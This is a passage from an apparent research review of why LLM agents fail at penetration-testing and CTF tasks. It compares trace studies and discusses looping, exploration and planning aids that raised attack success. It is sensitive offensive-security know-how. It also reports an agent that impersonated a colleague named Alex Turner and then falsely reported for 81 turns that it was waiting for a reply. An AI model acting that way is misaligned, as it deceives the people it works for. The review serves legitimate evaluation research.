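Evaluators can also detect a lack of variety from repeated attempts, without comparing plans. They often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks on the first attempt.

In one extreme case, every attempt at every task has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that ten attempts all fail is then 0.9^10, or about 35%, so pass@10 is about 65%.

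In the other extreme case, the model always tries the same plan, which always works on 10% of tasks and never works on the rest. The model therefore solves no more tasks in ten attempts than in one, so its pass@10 is still 10%. Both models have the same pass@1 of 10%.

The gap between 10% and 65% shows how much the model could gain if its attempts failed for different reasons. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends tracking results across repeated runs partly for this reason. Later runs add little if an agent finds the same weaknesses each time, but an agent with a moderate score per run may keep finding new ones.

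A high pass@10 doesn't prove that the model tried different plans. Suppose one plan would work on every task, but the model carries it out correctly only one time in ten. Pass@10 would be 65% even if the model never tried another plan, because random variation in execution can produce the same curve as variety in strategy.

A flat result can also mislead, because a model might try ten different plans on each hard task and fail every time for lack of knowledge that all the plans require. To distinguish this from repetition, an evaluator has to compare the plans in the ten failed traces. If they are all the same, the model did not test any alternatives, though those might all have failed too.

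## Do failed attacks fail in strategy or in execution?

Several teams have read the traces of failed attacks, and they disagree about whether the agents chose the wrong approach or carried out the right one badly. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues attributed 58% of the failures they read to planning and memory. In August 2026, Koyalwar reported in *Watching Agents Work* that in 46 of 54 failed runs, the agent had attacked the right flaw but could not finish the attack. If agents fail mainly because they mistype commands, better tools and manuals should help them quickly, but better tools won't help an agent that uses them on the wrong target.

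### Two hundred failed runs

Deng and colleagues took 40 failed runs from each of five penetration-testing systems, which they had tested with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The targets were XBOW, a collection of 104 short web challenges; the 13 practice machines from the 2023 PentestGPT study; and GOAD, a practice Windows network of five hosts. Two researchers labelled the traces independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. Deng and colleagues don't report how often the two disagreed.

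The researchers classified a failure as a capability gap if the agent had the right approach but mistyped its command, or if it lacked a tool or knowledge or misread output. If the agent had already used its tools successfully and still failed, they called it a "complexity barrier", meaning trouble with planning or with keeping track of findings.

| Group | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
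| Capability gap | Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% |
| Capability gap | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Complexity barrier | Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| Complexity barrier | Committed to one path too early | 16% |
| Complexity barrier | Kept surveying and never attacked | 12% |
| Complexity barrier | Completed stages but didn't join them into a chain | 12% |

The 58% of failures attributed to complexity barriers include forgetting as well as poor strategy, and some of the broken chains also came from lost information. Only premature commitment and endless surveying are clearly strategic errors. Together they account for 28% of failures, less than the 42% attributed to capability gaps.

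In one run the team describes, PentestGPT committed prematurely to guessing passwords. It had obtained scrambled copies of some passwords on a hard practice machine, and it made 47 failed attempts to recover the originals with different word lists and rules. It never considered another weakness in the login page that would have let it in without the password, even though the scrambled text contained a clue to this weakness.

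The mix of failures changed with the length of the task. On XBOW, where an attack usually takes one to three steps, 68% of failures were capability gaps. On GOAD, where it takes five to ten steps across several hosts, 79% were complexity barriers. The overall 58% share of complexity barriers therefore depends on the mix of targets in the sample, and for XBOW alone the share was 32%.

Some shift is expected, because longer attacks give agents more chances to choose a wrong path and more findings to lose track of. But part of the shift may come from the coding rule, which counts a failure as a complexity barrier only if the agent has already used the tools successfully. An agent deep into a network attack has almost always done so, while one that fails on the first step of a two-step task has had little chance to. Long runs would then get more complexity-barrier labels even if agents chose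 equally well on both kinds of target.

The team describes the 68% as failures that better tooling resolves, and they tested this idea on one system. PentestGPT with GPT-4o completed 27% of the XBOW tasks, then 38% once the researchers gave it the tool documentation and instructions it had lacked. That gain removed only 11 of the 73 percentage points it had been failing, or about 15% of its failures. Even the full set of tools in PentestGPT v2, which the team built later, raised GPT-5.2 only from 54% to 68%, removing 30% of its remaining failures. A failure can have more than one cause, so an agent that gets its command right may still not know what to do with the result.

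### What an expert would have done

Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, compared agents with human experts instead of sorting failures into categories. The team, from a Singapore Armed Forces test centre, wanted to know whether existing agents could produce attack scenarios for a large defence exercise. They ran Cochise, an agent built to attack networks, and OpenHands, a general coding agent, on the exercise network, which has 46 hosts in four compartments. Each agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made three runs, which lasted between 2 and 5.5 hours before infrastructure faults ended them.

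Both agents surveyed the network competently. Cochise never got into a machine. OpenHands got into one in all three runs but never moved on to another. The researchers then reviewed the stage where each agent got stuck, looking for decisions that a skilled tester with the same information would probably have made differently.

Cochise dismissed attacks without trying them when the target's software version didn't match the one listed. A tester would usually try them anyway, since a mismatch doesn't always prevent an attack from working. Cochise also kept pursuing weaknesses on the web server that could only leak information, and neglected other hosts that might have offered a way in. It gave up too early on some approaches and too late on others, so an instruction to be more or less persistent would have fixed only one of these errors.

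OpenHands had a different weakness. It lost its connection to the target eight times over the three runs, and each time it broke in again by the same method and went straight back to exploring. A skilled tester would typically have made the connection stable before exploring further. OpenHands also looked for further machines in only one part of the internal network.

These are failures of judgement, and memory doesn't seem to explain them. Tung and colleagues noticed that both agents kept track of their findings through long surveys, and they suggest that current models may no longer have the problem with forgetting that earlier researchers reported. The trace study gives some reason to doubt this, because forgetting was the largest of the complexity barriers it found, though some of its traces came from older models.

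The researchers based the comparison on their own experience of how testers behave, not on a human attempt at the same task. They also attributed a failure to the agent's choices whenever a human would have succeeded. This rule makes them more likely to classify a failure as strategic, because a good human tester would have avoided the execution errors too. For example, the unstable connections were a technical fault, and someone else classifying the failures might have said that OpenHands lacked the knowledge to fix them. The six runs used one model on one network, so they illustrate the mistakes but can't show how common each one is.

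### Fifty-four failures, one of discovery

Koyalwar found almost the opposite on web applications. He used Argus, a set of 60 targets that the security company Pensar built and rated as 2 easy, 27 medium and 31 hard. Some contain fake flags, to test whether an agent keeps searching when it should. Koyalwar discarded six targets as broken. He gave the agents no source code or hints, and told them little more than to hack the website. The models included Anthropic's up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four open-weight models: Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. Kimi K3 did best of those four, solving 45 of the 54 remaining targets.

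He then read 54 failed runs by hand. (The earlier 54 was the number of targets.) In one run, the agent failed to find the flaw. In 46, it attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. He doesn't break down the other seven.

The agents rarely followed the penetration-testing procedure of surveying a target before attacking it. They looked at part of an application and guessed what kind of flaw it had, based on what flaws usually look like. This is close to a generic tactic. On these targets, the guesses were usually right, and guessing took less time and money than a systematic search.

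Koyalwar concludes that the bottleneck is "getting from knowing to doing", and gives three examples. One agent named the right flaw and technique three times over forty turns, but did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack but failed because it hadn't encoded an ampersand in a web form. A third read the correct host name in a configuration file, then sent its requests to a different host 24 times in a row.

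Only the ampersand error is plainly a failure of execution. The agent that kept naming the right technique never tried it and kept choosing other things to do. It may have doubted that it could carry the technique out, but this looks like a failure of strategy, because the agent didn't act on its best available lead.

Koyalwar's selection of runs may also have left out failures of strategy. He read every failure in what he calls the admissible set, but leaves the details of his method to the conference talk that his article summarises. The set must exclude some failures. Kimi K3 missed 9 targets, and two sibling models from another family solved 32 and 26. If those two also tried all 54, the three models alone account for 59 failures. The excluded runs may, for example, be ones in which the agent strayed outside the target, and some of those could be failures of strategy.

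In the runs he read, he could see only a summary of the closed models' reasoning, so he had less evidence of what they intended. He also acknowledges that he can't yet distinguish models that lacked an ability from models that had it but didn't show it in that run. He tried two ways of making this distinction, and their results differed about fivefold.

Koyalwar works for ProjectDiscovery, a security company that promotes its own testing agent, Neo, and discusses the Argus targets when describing what Neo can do. The company benefits if customers believe that models already know enough and only need a product that helps them use what they know. Other findings in the audit are less convenient for the company, since cheap, openly available models with a minimal prompt together solved 52 of the 54 targets. The commercial interest is a reason for someone else to read the same traces, but it doesn't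 show that the counts are wrong.

### The studies count different things

Koyalwar mainly distinguishes finding a flaw from finishing the attack, while Deng and colleagues distinguish lacking a capability from navigating badly. An agent can find the right flaw and then navigate badly, so the 46 unfinished attacks can't all be counted as execution failures.

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in which the agent had found a way around the filter protecting a web page by step 31. Instead of using this bypass, the agent spent most of its remaining steps, up to the limit of 50, searching the site's image files for the flag. An auditor who asked only whether the agent had attacked the right flaw would answer yes and miss that it had abandoned the bypass.

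Bouchari and colleagues also found far more failures of discovery than Koyalwar, although they too used short web tasks. They chose 30 XBOW challenges and solved each one by hand for reference. Their agents on GPT-5 solved 19. The most elaborate of these agents, which wrote a plan before it attacked, had not identified the flaw in 7 of its 11 failures. In the other 4, it had the right plan but couldn't carry it out. Three of those four required a web browser, which the agent didn't have. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 also solved 19 and missed the flaws in the same seven challenges.

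Agents missed the flaw in 7 of 11 failures in Bouchari and colleagues' study and in 1 of 54 in Koyalwar's. The difference may come partly from how each study measured a miss. Bouchari and colleagues checked whether the agent's plan included the flaw, while Koyalwar checked whether the agent had attacked it. An agent that tries a dozen common attacks in turn may hit the right flaw without recognising it, which would pass Koyalwar's check but fail the other. Koyalwar also used newer models and different targets, and nobody has varied the check, the models and the targets separately.

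Several of the flaws that the GPT-5 agents missed were errors in business logic, where each part of an application works as its programmers intended but a user can abuse the rules, for instance by claiming the same discount twice. The agents mostly searched for familiar technical faults and didn't consider what the application was supposed to do. Guessing familiar flaws helped Koyalwar's agents, but similar guesses failed here because the flaws weren't familiar ones.

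*Hackers or Hallucinators?* reports failures of both strategy and execution, based on a reading of more than 1,500 logs, most of them from 15 scaffolds running DeepSeek v3.2. On a challenge that required combining several flaws, 83.3% of the analysed runs stalled because the agent hadn't found all the flaws or couldn't combine them. On a challenge with one publicly known flaw, about 57% of runs named the flaw but failed to build a working attack. Each figure comes from a single challenge, and the first doesn't separate missing a flaw from failing to combine flaws. The same team read the logs for both challenges, though, so the difference between the results is probably due more to the targets than to how the logs were classified.

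### Longer tasks and newer models

Studies that attribute failure to strategy tend to use longer attacks with more routes to choose from. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by keeping the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changing the targets. On simple web targets where each step leads to the next, every system got full control except one that stopped to wait for human instructions. The harder targets were ten Hack The Box machines released between February and April 2026, which have competing routes and dead ends. With 20 million tokens per run, Claude Code and PentestGPT v2 each got into two of the ten as an ordinary user and gained full control of none. The agents often used their tokens repeating local attempts, or stopped before trying other workable routes.

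The drop is large, but the simple targets were also older. Li and colleagues saw the models recognise these targets and recall the solutions, and suspect that web searches for solutions inflated PentestGPT v2's published scores. Memory probably contributed to the perfect results, since Bouchari and colleagues' agents solved only 19 of 30 challenges from one of the same collections. Some of the drop may therefore come from the models having no solutions to recall for the newer targets. Li and colleagues also had their own system to promote, designed for targets with many branches.

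A stronger model also improved results. When Deng and colleagues moved the five systems from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the systems' scores on XBOW rose from 27–39% to 40–49%. On GOAD, the systems compromised at most one of the five hosts with GPT-4o and one or two with GPT-5, which was still less than half of the network.

The XBOW part of the trace study and Koyalwar's audit are the closest to a like-for-like comparison. Both cover short web attacks, and in both the larger share of failures came from agents that had the right idea or lacked a specific tool or piece of knowledge. The two studies therefore roughly agree on short web attacks, even though their headline figures support opposite conclusions. Results differ most between short web attacks and network attacks, and Koyalwar didn't test networks.

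His results therefore can't show that the newest models have overcome failures of strategy, which may only appear on longer tasks. In three exploratory runs by Lovelace and colleagues on a practice machine with a longer task, Claude Opus 5 kept dividing its survey into smaller pieces and never got in. Two of the runs recorded no attempt at exploitation. Three runs are very few, but poor execution of good attacks doesn't explain these failures.

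### Giving the agent a plan

Traces show what went wrong, but not whether the agent would have succeeded with a better strategy. Researchers can test that by supplying the strategy and seeing what still fails. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gave agents human-written plans for web tasks outside security, and they succeeded in only 36.4% of cases. Unless the plans were poor, execution must have caused most of the remaining failures. In 10.4% of failures, the agent carried out the same action more than three times, so human planning did not eliminate repetition.

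A study run in mid to late 2025 by the security companies Irregular and Wiz suggests that AI agents' hacking attempts fail more in strategy than in execution. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten challenges modelled on real flaws. The agents solved nine, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*. They were highly proficient when the researchers directed them to a task, but did worse in a more realistic set-up with less direction. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* describes a sharp decline once the agents had to select targets, set priorities and adapt their strategy.

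This is evidence that choosing was the harder part, since the same models could carry out attacks once a person had narrowed the choice. But the comparison doesn't fully separate strategy from execution, because agents given less direction also have to explore more and so get more commands right. Naming a target also helps much less than giving a full plan. A stronger test would give agents a complete plan for a long network attack and count how often they still failed.

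### When failing to finish is a loop

The run in which the agent sent 24 requests to the wrong host fits three descriptions of failure. It was an execution error, because the agent had a suitable approach and got a detail wrong. Deng and colleagues would probably have recorded it as forgetting, because the agent had lost track of something it had read. The agent was also looping, since it kept making the same kind of request while the correct host name was in its transcript.

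A coder's label for a failed run depends on which moment the coder looks at. The first wrong request was a slip, but by the tenth, the more serious problem was that the agent hadn't checked why nothing was working. Coders who can give each run only one label have to choose between the original mistake and the agent's response to it, and two careful teams could choose differently. Lovelace and colleagues allowed several labels per run, and found looping in all three of the stalled Kimi K2.5 runs they reviewed, each time alongside another failure such as misread output.

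Li and colleagues describe one way an execution error turns into a failure of strategy. When an attack fails, the agent often attributes the failure to an unrelated cause. It may then keep working on a part of the attack that wasn't at fault, or abandon an approach that would have worked with a small correction.

The repeated break-ins by OpenHands are harder to classify. The method worked each time, so the agent had no reason to drop it. Its mistake was going straight back to exploring after each break-in, even though the lost connections were evidence against that plan. A program that searched for repeated commands would flag the break-ins, even though they were not the mistake.

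An evaluator could record both what first went wrong and how the agent responded over the next several turns. Better documentation might prevent a malformed command, but an agent that doesn't question its assumptions will get stuck again on the next unexpected error. Koyalwar doesn't report how many of the 46 unfinished attacks contained repetition like the 24 requests, so his audit can't show how often looping kept an attack from finishing.

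## Why do models repeat familiar approaches?

When an agent sends 24 requests to the wrong host, each failure is a reason to check the host name. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model would continue anyway. Training may have taught it to prefer typical answers. Its own earlier commands, still in the transcript, may make similar commands more likely. It may explore too little when choosing among uncertain options, or have no running estimate of how hard a path is. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, may also narrow the range of solutions it tries.

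Deng and colleagues tested one of the five causes, the lack of a difficulty estimate, on penetration-testing agents. The evidence for the other four comes mainly from simpler tasks, such as writing metaphors, pressing buttons and adding numbers, so their role in cyber attacks is an inference.

### When to stop trying

Suppose an agent finds a login page and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it has a certain kind of flaw. Each variant of the attack has a 0.3 chance of working if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise, so the first attempt has a 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 chance of success. Another approach has a 0.25 probability of being viable and the same 0.3 success rate if it is, so its first attempt has a 0.075 chance, and the agent is right to start with the login page.

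Each failure makes it less likely that the approach is viable. Five variants in a row would all fail with probability 0.7^5 = 0.168 if the flaw exists, and with certainty if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new viability:

(0.6 × 0.168) ÷ (0.6 × 0.168 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.20

| Failures so far | Probability that the approach is viable | Chance that the next variant works |
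|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 18.0% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 15.4% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 12.7% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 7.9% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 6.0% |

After four failed attempts at the login page, it is still a slightly better next try than the rival, but after five the rival is better. If the rival then fails once, its viability drops to 0.19 and the login page is ahead again, so an agent that went back to the login page would not be looping.

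An agent loops when it fails to make this update. If it still treats the login page as 60% likely to be viable after fifty failures, it will still compare 18% with 7.5% and never switch. Overconfidence can look the same to an observer. An agent that starts at 95% instead of 60% has reason to persist through eleven failures, even if it updates perfectly.

The calculation assumes that the two approaches take the same resources per try, that a failure of one is not evidence about the other, and that variants of a viable approach succeed or fail independently. The last assumption is often false. For example, if every variant contains the same wrong host name, they will all fail. The first failure then lowers the probability that the approach is viable to no lower than 0.51, and later failures add no evidence, yet the next variant has no chance of working. The agent should look for what its attempts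 have in common instead of retrying or abandoning the approach.

Agents outside security often fail to act on evidence that they are wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence of the agents' mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

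A language model, Claude, did the labelling for this study. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover. It does suggest that agents often fail to update on information they already have.

### A preference for typical answers

An agent can also update its beliefs correctly but have no alternative approach to switch to because it hasn't generated one. Training could cause this. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which makes common continuations more probable than rare ones. Developers then usually train it on human preferences, often with a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. If the reward model gives high scores only to the consensus favourite, this second stage will push the language model further towards it.

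*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the second part of this explanation. The study collected 25 independent human judgements per example and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores matched the judgements less well on answers of similar overall quality that annotators disagreed about. But the study did not compare models trained with and without such a reward, so it did not test whether the reward reduces variety.

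In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues measured how much models' answers vary. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. To compare two answers, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the largest group of answers compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues say the causes of the similarity between models are unclear, but suggest shared training data or training on text that other models wrote as possible explanations.

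Two answers can exceed the 0.8 similarity threshold even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the original study's answers to measure the similarity between different ideas given in response to the same request. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so this baseline doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. People also compare time to a river, so the models may simply be reproducing a human habit.

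Schaeffer and colleagues then asked 15 newer models for metaphors in several ways, including requests to avoid clichés or to choose something other than what most models would write. The answers became less alike on the similarity measures. Among answers that a model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which was not statistically significant. If agents respond similarly, telling them to "try something different" may produce new variants of familiar approaches more readily than new approaches.

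The models' reliance on brute force in 2023 and the agents' matching opening moves in 2024 fit this explanation, but neither study changed a model's training to see whether its attacks changed. Typicality also explains an agent's first choice better than its tenth, because by then the agent has nine failures to learn from, whereas a model writing a metaphor gets no feedback.

### The pull of earlier text

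A model chooses its next words to fit the preceding text, which lets it learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. But ten failed password guesses in a transcript also serve as examples of guessing passwords. If this explanation is right, the failures that should make an agent switch approaches could instead make it more likely to repeat itself.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in three of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each model chose among ten buttons with different average payouts. The researchers first gave it an artificial history that repeated one button up to 100 times, whether or not that button paid well. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest, which has 27 billion.

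Larger models still have some versions of this problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table that assigned a number to each word. On each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge, so any mistake had to be an execution failure. They scored each turn by whether the model added correctly to its previous total, so one wrong total didn't automatically make the next one count as wrong.

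They then replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was on turn 100, even though the sums were no harder. They call this self-conditioning. It also affected very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfectly accurate when an equally long history contained no errors.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the transcript may have helped. If the removal helped, an agent whose scaffold keeps all its old reasoning could be less protected from the effect.

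This experiment measures arithmetic errors, but an agent can repeat a bad strategy while carrying out every command correctly. The running-total task also didn't flag the inserted errors, whereas a failed command usually returns a message. To look for the effect in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three general agent benchmarks, which other researchers had annotated. They estimate that 20%, 48% and 33% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But they searched for annotations that mentioned repeated mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it is still working from the false assumption that caused it. Self-conditioning is therefore a possible cause of loops in cyber attacks, and a weaker one for models that reason before they act.

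### Settling too early

Exploration means trying an option to learn about it, even when another currently looks better. Researchers often study it with a multi-armed bandit, a task in which each button gives a reward at a different, unknown rate. A player who presses only the button that has done best so far may never discover a better one.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly between buttons with different chances of paying out. In the main version, the best of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times in more than 60% of its 500-round runs and then never returned to it. The only set-up that explored well used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each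 button's results calculated by a separate program. The same set-up failed without the summary, so GPT-4 made sensible choices only when another program calculated the results for it.

Schmied and colleagues found the same early commitment in Gemma 2. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the largest model tried an average of 6.5 buttons, and hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB, an algorithm that gives extra weight to options it has tried less often.

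They also asked the largest model to apply UCB itself by calculating a score for each button and pressing the one with the highest. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. When its reasoning was right, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In another 58%, it pressed the best button it had already tried. They call this the "knowing-doing gap". The agent in Koyalwar's audit similarly kept naming the right technique but never tried it, although nobody has shown that the two failures have the same cause.

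Newer models still commit to one option early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to find out which of two other agents did better work. In most runs, it settled on one within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and did not reconsider.

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5 on three search problems with deliberate traps. In one, the model uncovers values along branching paths. Trap paths start high but soon level off, while good paths start low and keep rising. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 62% of the score of a simple search program a few lines long. On the other two problems it reached 90% and 88%. Reasoning had helped with the running totals, but here GPT-5 mini scored lower on all three problems when it reasoned first. These scores come from one instance of each problem, though the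 models also generally trailed the simple programs in runs on 50 instances.

JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the same total number of queries among several separate runs and kept the best result. They prove that splitting can't beat an ideal single run on their problems, yet it improved the models' scores. One explanation is that a long history itself hurt the models' performance, which would link weak exploration to the influence of earlier text.

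The trap paths resemble the rabbit holes on hard practice machines, but greed doesn't fully explain why an attacker loops. In these experiments, the models stuck with options that had produced some reward, while a looping attacker repeats one that has produced none. A greedy agent that updated its estimates would leave the login page after the fifth failure. Weak exploration therefore explains premature commitment after a partial success, such as stealing a useless password list, better than it explains loops.

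Bandit problems are also easier than attacks in one respect, because the agent can see all its options. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 120 tasks in which an agent has to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one, switching a light can change others according to rules the agent cannot see. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with a success rate of 44%. These tasks are closer to investigating an unfamiliar network, but an agent can fail them either by running too few experiments or by reasoning badly about good ones.

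Exploring more doesn't always help. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents spent up to 100 steps exploring an environment before a separate, fixed model attempted a task there. Poor exploration could make that model perform worse than no exploration.

### No sense of how long a path is

The switching calculation assumed that an attempt at either approach takes the same effort. If an attempt on the login page instead takes 30 commands and one at the rival approach takes 3, the login page has a 0.6% chance of success per command and the rival has a 2.5% chance, so the agent should start with the rival.

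Deng and colleagues argue that agents can't make this comparison because they don't estimate a task's difficulty as they work. They attribute three different failures to this missing ability. An agent commits to a poor path because it can't tell whether the path needs 3 steps or 30. It keeps surveying because it can't tell when it has enough evidence to attack, and it forgets earlier findings because it doesn't monitor how full its transcript is.

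The researchers tested this by giving agents such an estimate. The rate of complexity barriers fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability gaps stayed the same. If both percentages refer to the same original set of failures, 31 of every 100 failures disappeared. This is more direct evidence than a resemblance to a button-pressing experiment, because the researchers changed the suspected cause in penetration-testing agents and the failures changed too.

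The PentestGPT v2 test doesn't establish that the missing estimate was the root cause. The system's estimates feed a search procedure that tracks alternative paths and drops unpromising ones, and an agent might benefit from having its alternatives listed even if the estimates were poor. One of the four quantities in the estimate is an approach's past success rate, which an agent needs for the Bayesian update. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent that doesn't know how hard a path is from one that doesn't learn from failure.

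### What reinforcement learning changes

Under reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that succeed. A solution that the model never tries earns no reward, so it can't become more likely. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. In one task, an agent must find a red light bulb before turning it on. An agent trained by a common method struggled because it didn't explore enough.

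Such training could also discard solutions that the model already had. Suppose a model knows two plans and always carries them out correctly. Plan A solves 80% of tasks and plan B solves the other 20%. Before training, the model picks A 70% of the time and B 30%. Because A earns more reward, training makes the model pick A 99% of the time.

| | Picks plan A | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved in ten attempts |
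|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 62% | 99% |
| After training | 99% | 79% | 82% |

The trained model does better than the original model with one attempt but worse with ten. Researchers disagree about how far real training follows this pattern. Some think training mainly makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already find, while others think it can also lead to new ones. Comparing the two models over many attempts helps distinguish these views, but may not reveal every solution the original model could have produced.

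Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could lead a model to try more options. They trained the smallest Gemma 2 model on bandit problems. The share of buttons it tried fell at first, but by the end of training it was 12% higher than at the start. A bonus for pressing an untried button raised the share further, from 50% to 70%. Training also weakened the model's tendency to copy the most frequent button in its history, though not when the history contained many repetitions.

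The behaviour that is rewarded and the length of training therefore seem to matter. But this result comes from a small model tested on the same kind of problem it was trained on. A model that practised on CTFs with familiar flaws might learn to try those flaws first everywhere, or it might learn to switch approaches when one fails. Testing this would require comparing one model's attack plans before and after such training. Without that comparison, the idea that reinforcement learning narrows the range of approaches cyber agents try remains a hypothesis.

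### The same mistake in people

People also get stuck on familiar methods, which psychologists call the Einstellung ("mental set") effect. In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, participants used three jars to measure out a given amount of water. A series of problems all had the same long solution: fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. The next problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Many participants used the long method, while people who hadn't done the earlier problems usually saw the short one.

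Sticking with the long method is closer to a generic tactic than to a loop, because the method had worked every time and still did. Luchins also included a problem that the long method couldn't solve but a single subtraction could, and many of the practised participants got stuck. Their failure is more like that of an agent that ignores a change in the evidence. The similarity doesn't show that people and models get stuck for the same reason. Luchins's participants acquired their habit in a few minutes of practice, whereas a model can have one from training before it runs its first command.

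## Do planning aids, memory or larger budgets help?

Several teams have tried to make attacking agents less repetitive by giving them planning aids, extra memory or a menu of larger actions. The results are also evidence about why agents repeat themselves. If agents loop because they forget what they have tried, a record of past attempts should reduce the looping; otherwise, it should change little. This evidence is imperfect because an aid can work for reasons its designers didn't intend, and most teams add several aids at once.

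### Estimating how hard a path is

PentestGPT v2, which Deng and colleagues described in 2026, estimates the difficulty of each path of attack from four signals:

- how many steps probably remain, compared with the other open paths
- how strong the evidence for the path is, from a bare guess to a login that worked
- how often attempts on the path have succeeded so far
- how much of the model's context window, the text it can read at once, is already full.

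The system keeps these estimates in a tree of possible attacks, outside the model's transcript. When a path looks hard, the system gathers more information before attacking. If the path still looks hard after several attempts, the system drops it.

The model itself estimates the number of remaining steps, and Deng and colleagues checked these estimates in 50 GPT-4o traces. The estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, a large error when a whole attack takes five to ten. But the model ranked the paths by length fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect ordering, so the system uses only the ranking. This slightly qualifies the team's diagnosis that agents can't tell a path of 3 steps from one of 30. GPT-4o could roughly tell which path was shorter, but earlier scaffolds didn't prompt it for this.

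The team doesn't say how many runs the fall in planning and memory failures from 58% to 27% is based on. It better documents its ablations, which compare versions of a system with and without a component. These used GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode.

| Version | XBOW web tasks solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | GOAD hosts compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
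| Plus structured tools and reference material | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus difficulty estimates and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Plus memory outside the transcript | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The complete system compromised the same four hosts of the GOAD network in all three trials, while none of the earlier systems compromised more than two. The earlier systems used their own tools, but better tools are unlikely to explain the difference because the new tools added no hosts in the GOAD ablation. Planning and memory each added one host, the smallest measurable gain on a five-host network. On long attacks, these agents seem to have been limited by how well they chose actions and remembered information, rather than by their tools.

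The team added the components in a fixed order, so the table can't show what memory would have done without the planner. It also doesn't separate the effect of the difficulty estimates from that of the tree. The team came closer to separating these in a tuning experiment with GPT-4o and 30 cases from older machines, where they varied how strongly the system avoided paths it had rated as difficult.

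| Avoidance of difficult paths | Steps completed | Backtracking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 12% |
| Chosen setting | 73.8% | 34% |
| Strongest setting | 69.8% | 51% |

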